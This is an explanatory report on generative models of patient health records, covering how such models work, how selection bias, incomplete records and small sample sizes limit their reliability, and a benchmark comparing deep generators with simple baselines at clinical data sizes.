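# Generative models of patients trained on small or mixed data, and how far to rely on them

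## What generative patient models are and what they are used for

A generative patient model is a machine-learning model that learns from many people's health records which diagnoses, test results and treatments occur together, in what order and how often. A trained model can summarise one patient as a short list of numbers, called the patient's *representation*. It can also generate the records of an artificial person, known as a *synthetic patient*, or continue a real person's history. These models are trained on very different amounts of data. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained their Comet models on 118 million patients. Yu, Hirpara and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Patient Digital Twin for Sequential Treatment of Oropharyngeal Squamous Carcinomas*, used data from 676 people with throat cancer, all from one hospital.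 For most rare diseases and single clinics, the number of patients available is closer to the second figure.

He, Sarwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI Models in Time-Varying Biomedical Data* that earlier machine learning in medicine was mostly *discriminative*, meaning that a model used predictors x to separate or fit one outcome y. A logistic regression for relapse, for example, estimates only p(y|x). A generative model estimates the distribution of the records themselves, p(x), or of the future given the past. It can therefore generate patient records, and it can also estimate the probability of relapse by counting how often relapse occurs in the futures it generates. The population and recording practices behind the training records make up the *training distribution*, which the model approximates, including its errors and omissions.

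### From health record to model input

This report uses an invented dataset, the *example registry*, to illustrate its arguments with numbers. The registry holds 600 patients with one disease and 40 variables for each, such as age, blood values and symptom scores. Hospital A contributed 500 of the patients and hospital B the other 100. Of the 600 patients, 30 have a rare subtype.

In its simplest form, the registry is a table with one row per patient and one column per variable. Medical codes fit the same format. In *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Choi, Biswal and colleagues (2017) represented each patient as a vector of counts, with one position for each diagnosis, drug and procedure code. These counts lose the order of events. To keep the order, modellers have usually divided the record into equal intervals, such as hours, and filled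 the empty cells with estimates. In *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards information and introduces bias. They define the alternative, an *event stream*, as a chronological list of events, each with a time t, a type c and a value v, which leaves no gaps to fill. For example, a creatinine result of 110 at 9.40 on 3 March is one event.

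For many models, the stream must then be converted into a sequence of *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary. In Comet, a diagnosis code takes one to three tokens, ordered from broad category to detail. A laboratory result takes two, one for the test and one for the value's decile among all results for that test. The model cannot distinguish two values in the same decile, and Waxler and colleagues acknowledge this loss. Other tokens mark elapsed time.

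These choices affect both how well a model predicts and how much computation it needs. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, trained eight models with the same network design on records from a children's hospital, changing only the tokens. Putting a test and its value into one joint token gave better predictions than separate tokens on 73 of 74 tasks, with 39.5% less computation. Their explanation is that a model with separate tokens has to learn from limited data which value belongs to which test. The advantage of joint tokens held on adult records from another hospital. The best way of encoding time did not transfer, because it depended on the ages of the patients in training.

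### Variational autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* consists of two neural networks trained together. Schächter, Hackenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Using Latent Representations to Link Disjoint Longitudinal Data for Mixed‐Effects Regression*, set out the steps for a rare-disease registry, and with the example registry's 40 variables they run as follows:

1. The *encoder* takes a patient's record x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of a few dimensions, say three. These define a small cloud of plausible positions, q(z|x), in the *latent space*, the space in which representations lie.
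2. The program draws one position z from that cloud.
3. The *decoder* takes z and outputs a probability distribution over all 40 variables, p(x|z).
4. Training adjusts both networks to maximise, on average over patients,

   E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder gives high probability to the record that went in. For numerical variables with normally distributed noise, this means a small squared error. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here it compares the patient's cloud with p(z), a simple *prior* that is usually the standard normal distribution. In each dimension the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when the cloud equals the prior (μ = 0, σ = 1). For a narrow cloud far from the centre, at μ = 2 with σ =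 0.5, it is about 2.3, so training puts a patient there only if reconstruction improves by more than β times that amount.

Computing the exact probability of a record would require an integral over every possible z, which is intractable for a neural network. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that with β = 1 the objective never exceeds the logarithm of that probability, so training can raise this lower bound instead. Other values of β change the balance between accurate reconstruction and an orderly latent space. Without any penalty, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the model could give each input its own narrow region, far from the others, and leave the latent space "fractured". Distances between patients would then mean little, and a position drawn at random would probably fall in a gap.

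After training, the mean μ serves as the patient's representation. To make a synthetic patient, the program draws z from the prior and runs only the decoder. Schächter and colleagues used the representations to compare people with spinal muscular atrophy, a rare disease that weakens the muscles. The patients' clinics had measured movement with five different tests. Each test had its own encoder and decoder, and all of them shared one latent space.

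### Event-sequence transformers

When the order and timing of illness matter, researchers usually use a *transformer*, the kind of network behind chatbots, which computes each prediction from a weighted combination of everything earlier in the sequence. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a transformer trained on data from 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank study. Its input is each diagnosis paired with the age at which it was first recorded, plus sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol. It outputs a rate λ, in events per day, for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death.

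The rates work like competing alarm clocks. If Λ is the sum of all the rates, the chance that diagnosis j comes next is λⱼ/Λ, and the time until the next event follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/Λ. Suppose only two diagnoses were possible, with rates of 0.0002 and 0.0003 per day. The first would come next with probability 0.4, after an average wait of 2,000 days for either. Training minimises one loss for the type of event and another for its timing. When diagnosis j arrives after T days, the two add up to

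ΛT − log λⱼ

To achieve a low loss, the model must therefore assign a high rate to the diagnosis that occurred and low rates overall while nothing happened. A person's rates change with age even in healthy years, so Shmatko and colleagues inserted artificial "no event" tokens, on average one every five years, and the model updates the rates at each one.

To produce a future, the program draws a waiting time for every diagnosis, adds the diagnosis with the shortest wait to the patient's history, and repeats. Risks can be estimated from many such futures. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer on intensive-care records and sampled 50 futures per patient. If 50 futures show whether a patient needs a ventilator, and the patient needs one in 20 of them, the forecast is 40%.

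### Adversarial and diffusion generators

Two further families mainly produce tables of synthetic patients. A *generative adversarial network* has a generator G, which turns random numbers z into a record, and a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a record is real. Training alternates between them. The discriminator's parameters move to increase

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

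and the generator's move to decrease it, until the discriminator does no better than chance. Choi and colleagues had to adapt the scheme, since a generator outputs continuous numbers and medical codes are counts. Their generator produces a compressed representation, and a decoder trained beforehand turns it into codes. They also describe the typical failure, *mode collapse*, in which different random inputs all lead to the same output. In the example registry a generator could pass the discriminator's test with patients of the common subtype alone. *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019) addresses such imbalance with a generator that takes the wanted category as an input, and with a sampling scheme that shows rare categories more often during training.

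A *diffusion model* generates data by removing noise. TabDDPM (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) adds random noise to a real record in many small steps until nothing of the record remains. For categories such as sex or tumour stage, adding noise means replacing the value at random. A network learns to reverse these steps by predicting the noise in numerical columns, using mean squared error as the loss, and the original category in categorical columns. To generate a new record, the model starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards.

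Kotelnikov and colleagues found that TabDDPM, a diffusion model, beat the variational and adversarial alternatives on most of their benchmarks. They also ran a much simpler *baseline generator*, SMOTE, which makes a new record by interpolating between a real one and a near neighbour. They argue for TabDDPM over SMOTE mainly on privacy grounds, because an interpolated record lies on the line between two real ones. SMOTE is still a baseline worth taking seriously for a dataset of 600 patients. All three deep families (variational, adversarial and diffusion) remain in use, and *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares its own method with models from each.

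### What "reliable" means for each use

*Similar-patient search* and *subgrouping* need only the representations. In a search, a clinician looks for the recorded patients most similar to the current one, to see how they fared. The search is reliable if closeness in latent space reflects medically relevant similarity, which the training objectives above do not guarantee. Subgrouping sorts the representations into clusters as candidate types of a disease. The same clusters should return when someone retrains the whole model on a resample of the patients or with a new random seed (*refit stability*), and they should differ in something beyond the data used to form them. Good reconstruction does not show that a model meets any of these requirements.

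*Risk forecasts* have to meet two separate standards, ranking and calibration. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random one who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. If 60 patients in the example registry relapse within a year and 540 do not, there are 32,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 means the model orders 25,920 of them correctly. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among 100 patients with a forecast of 20%, about 20 should relapse. Halving every forecast would leave the AUC unchanged but make well-calibrated forecasts too low. A clinic that wants to call in its fifty highest-risk patients needs good ranking, while a patient deciding whether a 20% risk justifies a toxic drug needs that figure to be accurate.

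TWICE ranked patients by risk about as well as the best conventional model but estimated the risk itself less accurately. Across 19 intensive-care outcomes, its average AUC was 0.836, against 0.834 for the strongest of 144 conventional configurations trained directly on those outcomes. Its average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.030, against 0.012. Lyu and colleagues had not recalibrated the forecasts, and doing so might close some of that gap.

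*Synthetic patients* are used in place of real ones when a hospital cannot share its records, or to enlarge a dataset. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) separates three measures: fidelity (resemblance to the real data), utility (whether an analysis of the synthetic data works on real patients) and privacy. These can conflict, since a generator that reproduced its training records, a fault called *memorisation*, would have perfect fidelity and no privacy. Fidelity is also usually measured across a population. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports correlations above 0.98 between simulated and real frequencies of diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory tests. Such agreement would help in planning a hospital's workload.

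Such a figure is much less informative about a single person. Delphi-2M's simulated futures from age 60 closely matched the population's disease rates at 70 to 75, but in the first simulated year only 17% of the diagnoses were correct for the individual, compared with 12–13% using age and sex alone. The same model did well on utility, since a copy trained only on synthetic histories reached an average AUC of 0.74 on real people, 0.03 below the original.

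The most demanding use is the *digital twin*, a simulation of one patient's course that follows the real patient's data and predicts what a different treatment would do. Yu and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to generate patients before treatment and a separate predictor, built from decision trees, to forecast what follows each treatment. A twin is reliable only if its forecast responds correctly to a change in treatment, and accurate forecasts under ordinary care do not establish that.

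Lyu and colleagues conclude that TWICE "is not yet a twin". They tested its response to drugs directly by writing drug orders into the records of patients with high potassium. Insulin, which lowers potassium, raised the predicted chance of an acceptable result within four hours by 1.8 percentage points. Potassium chloride also raised it, by 1.3 points, even though it adds potassium. The model reproduced four known side effects of drugs, so it had learned something about what drugs do. But doctors order treatments based on how ill patients are, so an order in the record can also be a sign of how ill they are.

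### Too few patients, and the wrong ones

A model can fall short of any of these standards for two different reasons. One is *random error*, which comes from chance in which patients entered the data. Suppose 12 of the 30 rare-subtype patients in the example registry respond to a drug. The estimated response rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 58%. With 120 such patients and the same proportion responding, the interval would shrink to about 31% to 49%. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the random error, even if the data are collected in the same way.

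*Systematic error* comes from which patients are in the data and how their information was recorded. Suppose half the patients at both hospitals suffer from fatigue. Hospital B asks every patient and records 50%, while Hospital A notes fatigue only when a patient complains and records 20%. The registry then shows 25%, give or take 3.5 points. Adding ten times as many patients, collected in the same way and the same proportions, would narrow the margin to 1.1 points but leave the estimate at 25%, half the true rate. A generative model trained on these records would reproduce the 25% in its synthetic patients, and its representations might separate patients by hospital because the hospitals record fatigue differently. A pattern learned from where or how data were recorded, rather than from illness, is a *source effect*.

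Delphi-2M has this problem despite its size. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people whose history already contained another hospital record. Some of that difference is presumably real, since people ill enough to need a hospital tend to return, but Shmatko and colleagues judge that some of it is an artefact of incomplete records. *Medical world models* (2026) makes the general point that in health records "the recorded future is not purely biological".

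Adding different data can correct systematic error, for example records from the missing group or careful measurements from a second hospital. In a small dataset, however, random error tends to hide systematic error. Suppose 25 of the 30 rare-subtype patients came from hospital A and 5 from hospital B, and 9 and 3 of them responded, giving rates of 36% and 60%. The difference could be chance, or the hospitals could be treating different patients or recording response differently, and thirty records are not enough to tell which.

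## Checking who is in the training data and how they were recorded

Differences between hospitals are easier to investigate before training, while someone can still ask the hospitals what they did. In the audit, the builder counts the patients, outcomes and visits in each subgroup, compares the sample with the population the model will serve, traces each variable to its source, and finds out what is missing and why.

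### Counting patients, outcomes and visits

A large total can hide groups that are too small to learn from. Suppose the example registry breaks down like this:

| Group | Patients | Relapses within a year | Average visits per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, common subtype | 475 | 44 | 6 |
| Hospital A, rare subtype | 25 | 3 | 6 |
| Hospital B, common subtype | 95 | 12 | 2 |
| Hospital B, rare subtype | 5 | 1 | 2 |

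Relapse forecasts for the rare subtype must be based on four relapses, only one of them from hospital B. The number of visits also matters, because most information is recorded when a patient is seen. Hospital B's patients had two visits each, so their records show little about how the disease develops over time and may miss a mild relapse between visits.

Patients are worth counting both before and after any exclusions, because researchers often drop those with too few data, which changes who remains. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 people who had received an anaesthetic. Anaesthetists had graded each person's health partly by examining them, so the grade did not depend only on the record. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and procedure, patients with a life-threatening disease had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days in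 the preceding year as healthy patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Including only patients with at least two blood tests, for example, therefore favours sick people.

Rules for filtering patient records can also remove a larger share of some ethnic groups than of others. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to four large databases. At Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles, requiring one recorded medication kept 33% of patients, and requiring six years of observation kept 18%. Sixteen of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients there. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the size of each group before and after filtering.

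### Comparing the sample with the population

UK Biobank, which supplied Delphi-2M's training data, is a good example because its organisers knew whom they had invited. They wrote to 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of 22 assessment centres, and 5.45% took part. In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) compared participants with non-respondents, national surveys and death statistics. In the least deprived areas, 8.3% of those invited joined, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of participants smoked and 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 22% and 10.9% nationally. At ages 70 to 74, participants' death rates were below the national rates by 46.2% for men and 55.5% for women.

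The effect of selection has a simple form. Let p(x) be the share of the target population with characteristics x, and s(x) the chance that such a person enters the data. The training distribution is then

p_train(x) = p(x) · s(x) / Σ p(x′) · s(x′)

The sum over all kinds of patient x′ is the overall chance of inclusion, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to one again. In UK Biobank the overall chance was 0.0545, so the share of participants from the least deprived areas is about 1.5 times their share of the invited population (0.083/0.0545), and for people from the most deprived areas it is about 0.6 times. A model trained on these data will generate patients who are too affluent and too healthy, even if the training goes perfectly.

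Selection can distort associations as well as frequencies. Suppose 5% of 1,000 younger people and 10% of 1,000 older people are in poor health. Younger people have a 10% chance of joining a study whatever their health, while older people have a 20% chance if they are healthy and a 5% chance if they are in poor health. The study would have 100 younger participants and 185 older ones, with five in poor health in each group. Poor health would then look rarer among older people (2.7%) than among younger people (5%).

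van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, found this very reversal. Participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health. In census data for the population that UK Biobank had invited, the older group was about five percentage points more likely to do so.

Researchers disagree about how much an unrepresentative cohort matters. Fry and colleagues argue that links between exposures and diseases found in such a cohort can still hold widely. Van Alten and colleagues compared 21 associations among social and health variables with census data, and all 21 differed. However, they found that correcting for selection changed most associations between lifestyle and mortality only a little, except that the hazard ratio for death associated with physical inactivity rose from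 1.34 to 2.03. So Fry and colleagues' argument holds for some associations but not others, and a model builder cannot tell which without outside data. The argument does not cover disease frequencies, which a generative model also learns.

### Weighting and the effective sample size

A builder who knows the make-up of the target population can correct the sample by weighting patients. Each patient's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the sample. Suppose half the people the model will serve attend hospital B, which contributed a sixth of the patients in the example registry. Hospital A's patients then each get a weight of 0.5/0.833 = 0.6, and hospital B's each get a weight of 0.5/0.167 = 3.

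This costs precision, because a few patients now carry much of the result. If each patient's value has variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² · Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average of n patients has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the registry, the weights sum to 500 × 0.6 + 100 × 3 = 600, and their squares sum to 500 × 0.36 + 100 × 9 = 1,080. The effective sample size is 600²/1,080, or about 333, so the 600 patients provide about as much information as 333 drawn evenly from the target population. For the 30 patients with the rare subtype, the same weights give an effective sample size of about 17.

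Weighting can reduce the effective sample size just as steeply in a huge cohort. Van Alten and colleagues estimated each UK Biobank participant's chance of taking part from characteristics also recorded in the census, such as education, home ownership, region and self-reported health, and weighted people by the inverse of that chance. The weights removed 87% of the bias on average in associations between yes-or-no variables. But judging by the spread of the weights, the effective sample size fell from 491,268 to 200,810, and in actual regressions it averaged about 157,000, or 32% of the original number.

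Weights correct only for characteristics that the builder of a patient model knows for both the sample and the population. When van Alten and colleagues built the weights without the two variables whose association they were estimating, the average correction fell from 87% to 69%. Traits that no census measures, such as personality, may also affect who volunteers.

Weighting also cannot restore a group with no members. If s(x) is zero for some kind of patient, p_train(x) is zero too, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. If a tenth of the target population are children and both hospitals in the registry treat only adults, no set of weights on the registry's 600 adults will yield a child's record. Weighting can only let adults stand in for children, on the assumption that the disease is the same in both. Van Alten and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting their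 target, the census data, to people of the right age living near an assessment centre, so their weights make UK Biobank resemble that population and not Britain as a whole.

Weighting changes how much each record counts but does not change its contents. In the registry, the weights raise the recorded rate of fatigue from 25% to 35%, still well below the true 50%. Correcting the remaining gap requires knowing how each hospital recorded fatigue.

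### Tracing each variable to its source

For every variable, the builder should find out who recorded it and when, which patients that source was available for, and what a blank means. Hospital A notes fatigue only when a patient complains, so the builder can code its 400 blanks as "unknown" instead of "no fatigue".

Delphi-2M's training participants had to be alive when UK Biobank recruited them, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, but their histories run from birth. The training data therefore contain hundreds of thousands of childhoods and early adulthoods in which nobody dies. A model fitted to them will put the death rate before recruitment close to zero. It will also underestimate the rates of diseases that often kill, such as cancers, because people who died of them before recruitment could not join.

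The sudden appearance of deaths at recruitment also causes a problem because UK Biobank recorded smoking, alcohol and body mass at the same visit. A model could have learned to associate simply having these entries with a higher risk of death. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues moved the entries in time at random, to anywhere from 20 years before the visit to 40 years after it. They note that this probably also makes the model underestimate the true effects of smoking, drinking and weight.

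The diagnoses came from questionnaires, general practices, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries, and some participants lacked one or more of these sources for some periods. When a person's hospital data are missing, so is every diagnosis that only hospitals make. A single hospital diagnosis in a person's history shows that hospital data were available. This helps to explain why Delphi-2M's predicted rates for hospital-only diseases were ten times higher in people with another hospital record. For septicaemia, a dangerous reaction to infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the ratio was eight.

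The training loss encourages this because it penalizes a high predicted event rate during a period with no recorded events by the same amount whether the person stayed well or the hospital's data never arrived.

This kind of pattern can arise without a medical cause. Suppose 10% of the registry's 600 patients get a serious infection, regardless of their medical history. Only inpatient files record it, and the registry has those for just 300 patients, so it shows 30 of the 60 infections. Of those 300 patients, 120 have an unrelated inpatient diagnosis, and 12 of these 120 have a recorded infection, a rate of 10%. The remaining 480 patients in the registry have 18 recorded infections, a rate of 3.75%, because 300 of them have no inpatient file. A model would learn that having any other inpatient diagnosis nearly triples the risk of infection.

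Testing on new patients whose records have the same gaps would make that false rule look like predictive skill. Another inpatient diagnosis appears in 40% of the patients with a recorded infection and in 19% of the rest, which gives an AUC of about 0.61 if ties count as half. If the files were complete, it would appear in 40% of both groups, and the AUC would drop to 0.5.

In their main test of Delphi-2M, Shmatko and colleagues obtained an average AUC of about 0.76 on 100,639 held-out participants, but these participants came from the same volunteer cohort as the training data, and their records lacked the same sources. The score therefore doesn't separate accuracy in predicting illness from accuracy in predicting whose hospital data were available. The model's ranking was only slightly worse in Danish registries, which suggests that much of its accuracy came from predicting illness.

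Source effects also appear in the models themselves. Shmatko and colleagues found that a disease tended to influence Delphi-2M's predictions of another disease more when both came from the same source. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a related model on 502,383 UK Biobank participants and split its internal representations into 7,712 components. Some of these corresponded to recording artefacts, although the model was never given labels for the source of a diagnosis. Deleting the column that names the hospital is therefore a poor safeguard, because a model may infer the source from the diagnoses.

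### Finding what is missing and why

A missing diagnosis can mean that the patient is well, that nobody ran the test, that a doctor saw the result but did not enter a diagnosis code, or that the patient received care elsewhere. Routine data rarely show which of these happened. UK Biobank is a partial exception because its staff took blood from participants at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to.

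Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared those blood results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of the people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of it. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. One abnormal value is not a diagnosis, and doctors may reasonably leave a borderline result uncoded. But the omissions were strongly related to recent testing. Among people with values in the diabetes range, 99% of those whose general practice had tested them in the previous year already had a record, compared with 39% of the others.

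Over the next five years, doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants and in those from deprived areas, and the severity of the anaemia did not explain the difference. Disadvantaged groups therefore don't always have less complete records, so anyone building a model has to measure the direction of this bias in each dataset.

Jeong and colleagues then trained models to identify people with no diagnosis who should have a blood test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with abnormal values than models trained on blood results. The models' ranking also depended on how they were evaluated. Among the main anaemia models, the one that best predicted later recorded diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low.

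In the United States, much of what is missing is in another organisation's files. Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, measured how much two Massachusetts hospital networks' records missed for older patients with cardiovascular conditions. They linked the records to claims from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, which should list all the care it covers. They used a published algorithm to rank patients by how complete their records were likely to be. The networks' own files contained only 21–28% of the heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds among the lower 80% of patients, compared with 55–66% among the top 20%.

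Kar and colleagues developed their models in one hospital network and tested them in the other. For heart attacks and strokes, the model for patients with fragmented records had an AUC of 0.750 when outcomes came only from the second network's own records, but 0.659 when claims supplied the missing events. The AUC for death barely changed (0.744 and 0.743), as expected, since the records captured about 80% of deaths even in these patients. Testing in the second network had not exposed the problem because its records had the same kind of gap.

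Keeping only patients with fairly complete records can change the mix of patients in the training data. In Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, the records of a Florida network contained on average 20% of the visits and admissions in patients' insurance claims. Chronic conditions and medications were recorded with acceptable accuracy once a record captured about 30%, but Hispanic patients made up 28% of those below this threshold and only 19% of those above it. In a second network, in Louisiana, Hispanic patients were the group most likely to have complete records. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* recommends including only patients who get their primary care from the organisation that keeps the records, and acknowledges that selecting for completeness tends to favour less healthy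 people. After applying either rule, the builder needs to repeat the first step and count the groups again.

### Routine records compared with research cohorts

Research cohorts tend to over-represent healthy people because volunteers are healthier than average, while hospital and general-practice records tend to over-represent sick people because illness generates more records. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, argue that models built on routine care records can learn little about the period before symptoms, because those records include very few healthy people. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* points out that insurance claims, by contrast, may over-represent healthy people where existing conditions make cover harder to get.

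Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Transformer*, trained a model with nearly the same design as Delphi-2M on the records of 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a system of 11 hospitals and more than 200 clinics. Its median AUC was 0.871 for the next diagnosis but just above 0.70 for diagnoses three years ahead. Delphi-2M's average AUC was lower at first, at 0.76, but was still 0.70 after ten years. The populations differ, so the comparison is only a loose guide to how the data affect performance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hospital records are dense around each episode of care, which helps the model predict the next few weeks, but miss care outside the network, which makes predictions over years less accurate. If so, the high short-term figure partly reflects how doctors document an illness they are already investigating.

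Lutsker and colleagues instead trained on a cohort of about 15,000 people, each with up to 667 kinds of measurement. Few builders can collect that much data, but they can often measure one doubtful variable in a small subsample. In the example registry, someone could ask 50 randomly chosen patients at hospital A whether they suffer from fatigue. If 25 said yes, the 95% interval would run from about 36% to 64%. That would rule out the recorded 20% and show that the difference between the hospitals came largely from how fatigue was recorded.

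## Judging whether there are enough patients

After auditing and correcting the records, a builder still has to decide whether there are enough patients. For a single quantity, such as a response rate, quadrupling the number of patients halves the random error. But a generative model has to estimate a whole distribution, and the number of patients it needs can grow very steeply as variables are added.

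### How error falls with more patients

Patients who match closely on every variable are rare. Splitting each of the example registry's 40 variables at its median creates 2^40 possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and the registry has 600 patients to spread among them. To estimate how common a certain kind of patient is, a method therefore has to count patients within some distance h of that kind, and the choice of h is a compromise:

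- A large h blurs real differences. This error is proportional to h^s, where s is the smoothness of the true distribution, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it.
- A small h leaves few patients to count. In d dimensions the neighbourhood holds about n·h^d patients, so the random error is about 1/√(n·h^d).

The total is smallest when the two errors are about equal, which happens at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)). The error is then proportional to

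n^(−s/(2s+d))

The statistician Charles Stone established this rate in the early 1980s, as Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024) recount in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation*. No method, including neural networks, can beat it for all smooth distributions without further assumptions. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) proved in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* that diffusion models come close to it. They measured error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of records.

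Halving the error requires 2^(2+d/s) times as many patients. For s = 2, that is 8 times as many with two variables, 128 times with ten, and about 4 million times with 40.

Medical variables rarely vary in 40 independent directions. If age, severity and inflammation largely determine the registry's other variables, the records lie close to a three-dimensional surface, so the effective d is about three and halving the error takes about 11 times as many patients. Oko and colleagues proved a similarly faster rate for data on a flat surface. For curved surfaces, *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (2024) points out that one earlier error bound still contained a factor that grows quickly with the number of recorded variables. The error can therefore shrink at the faster rate and still be large with 600 patients.

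Independence between variables also helps. Vandermeulen and colleagues draw a graph in which lines join variables that depend on each other directly, and in each round they remove one variable from every connected group. The smallest number of rounds that empties the graph, r, replaces d. Suppose the registry's other 39 variables all depend on severity but, among patients of equal severity, not on each other. Removing severity leaves 39 unconnected variables, each its own group, so the second round removes them all and r = 2. For distributions that change at a limited rate (s = 1), halving the error then takes 16 times as many patients, compared with about 4 trillion times without this structure.

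A builder cannot use these formulas to calculate how many patients to recruit, because the formulas leave out constant factors and apply to continuous variables, and because nobody knows the true structure of a disease in advance. But the formulas suggest that on small datasets a method with strong built-in assumptions may do as well as a flexible one.

### A benchmark at clinical sizes

Researchers usually compare generators on datasets with tens of thousands of rows. In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) cut eight public datasets to 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 training rows, as far as each dataset's size allowed, and added four clinical datasets that were already small. He preregistered the hypothesis, the main measure and the analyses before the 2,220 main runs.

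Three of the seven generators were deep models: the diffusion model TabDDPM, a variational autoencoder for tables (TVAE) and a conditional adversarial network (CTGAN). The other four were baselines. One drew each column independently and so lost every relationship between columns. A *Gaussian copula* kept each column's distribution and added correlations between pairs of columns. The remaining two were versions of SMOTE, which interpolates between a real record x and a near neighbour x′:

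x_new = x + u(x′ − x), with u drawn between 0 and 1

If x is a 50-year-old with a creatinine of 80 and x′ is a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 120, u = 0.25 gives a synthetic patient aged 52.5 with a creatinine of 90. The standard version interpolates only between patients with the same outcome, while the other ignores the outcome.

The main measure was utility. Shrivastava trained three ordinary classifiers on the synthetic records, had them predict a yes-or-no outcome for real people, and averaged their AUCs. A separate sample of real records, used in place of synthetic ones, showed what score to aim for. Each method that had settings to tune got about 20 attempts at each size, and Shrivastava then ran the best configuration with five random seeds. These are some of the results for SUPPORT2, a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients:

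| Training data for the classifiers | 200 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows | 5,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.943 |
| SMOTE | 0.899 | 0.913 | 0.922 | 0.940 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.799 | 0.816 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| TVAE | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.925 |
| TabDDPM | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.834 | 0.886 |
| CTGAN | 0.639 | 0.542 | 0.534 | 0.883 |

Shrivastava counted a win for a deep model only if its average beat the best baseline by more than the variation between seeds. In 23 of the 24 pairings of a dataset with a deep model, the deep model did not win at any size. The exception was TVAE, which won on a diabetes dataset at 500 rows, but the baselines were ahead again at every larger size. CTGAN had the lowest score of the three deep models on all eight datasets at both 200 and 500 rows. Yet adversarial networks, including CTGAN, were the most common method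 among the 37 health studies reviewed in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*. The smallest real cohort in those studies had 18 patients.

The best baseline beat every deep model on all the datasets from 2,000 rows upward, but on only 62% of them at the three smallest sizes, so these results do not show that the baselines are better on small datasets. In 81% of all comparisons, the best two methods differed by less than the variation between seeds, partly because the two versions of SMOTE kept swapping ranks. Shrivastava concludes that at small sizes there is no measurable reason to prefer a deep generator, which also takes far longer to train (104 seconds on average for TabDDPM, against 0.1 for SMOTE). He had wrongly predicted that the ranking of the deep models would be unstable at small sizes. It changed least between 200 and 500 rows, where he thinks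 all three were doing badly in the same way.

The seven methods ranked differently on the four naturally small datasets than on the cut-down ones. Shrivastava compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, and found averages of only 0.57 to 0.64. TabDDPM came first on a heart-disease dataset, while TVAE came first on a heart-failure dataset and tied with SMOTE on a third.

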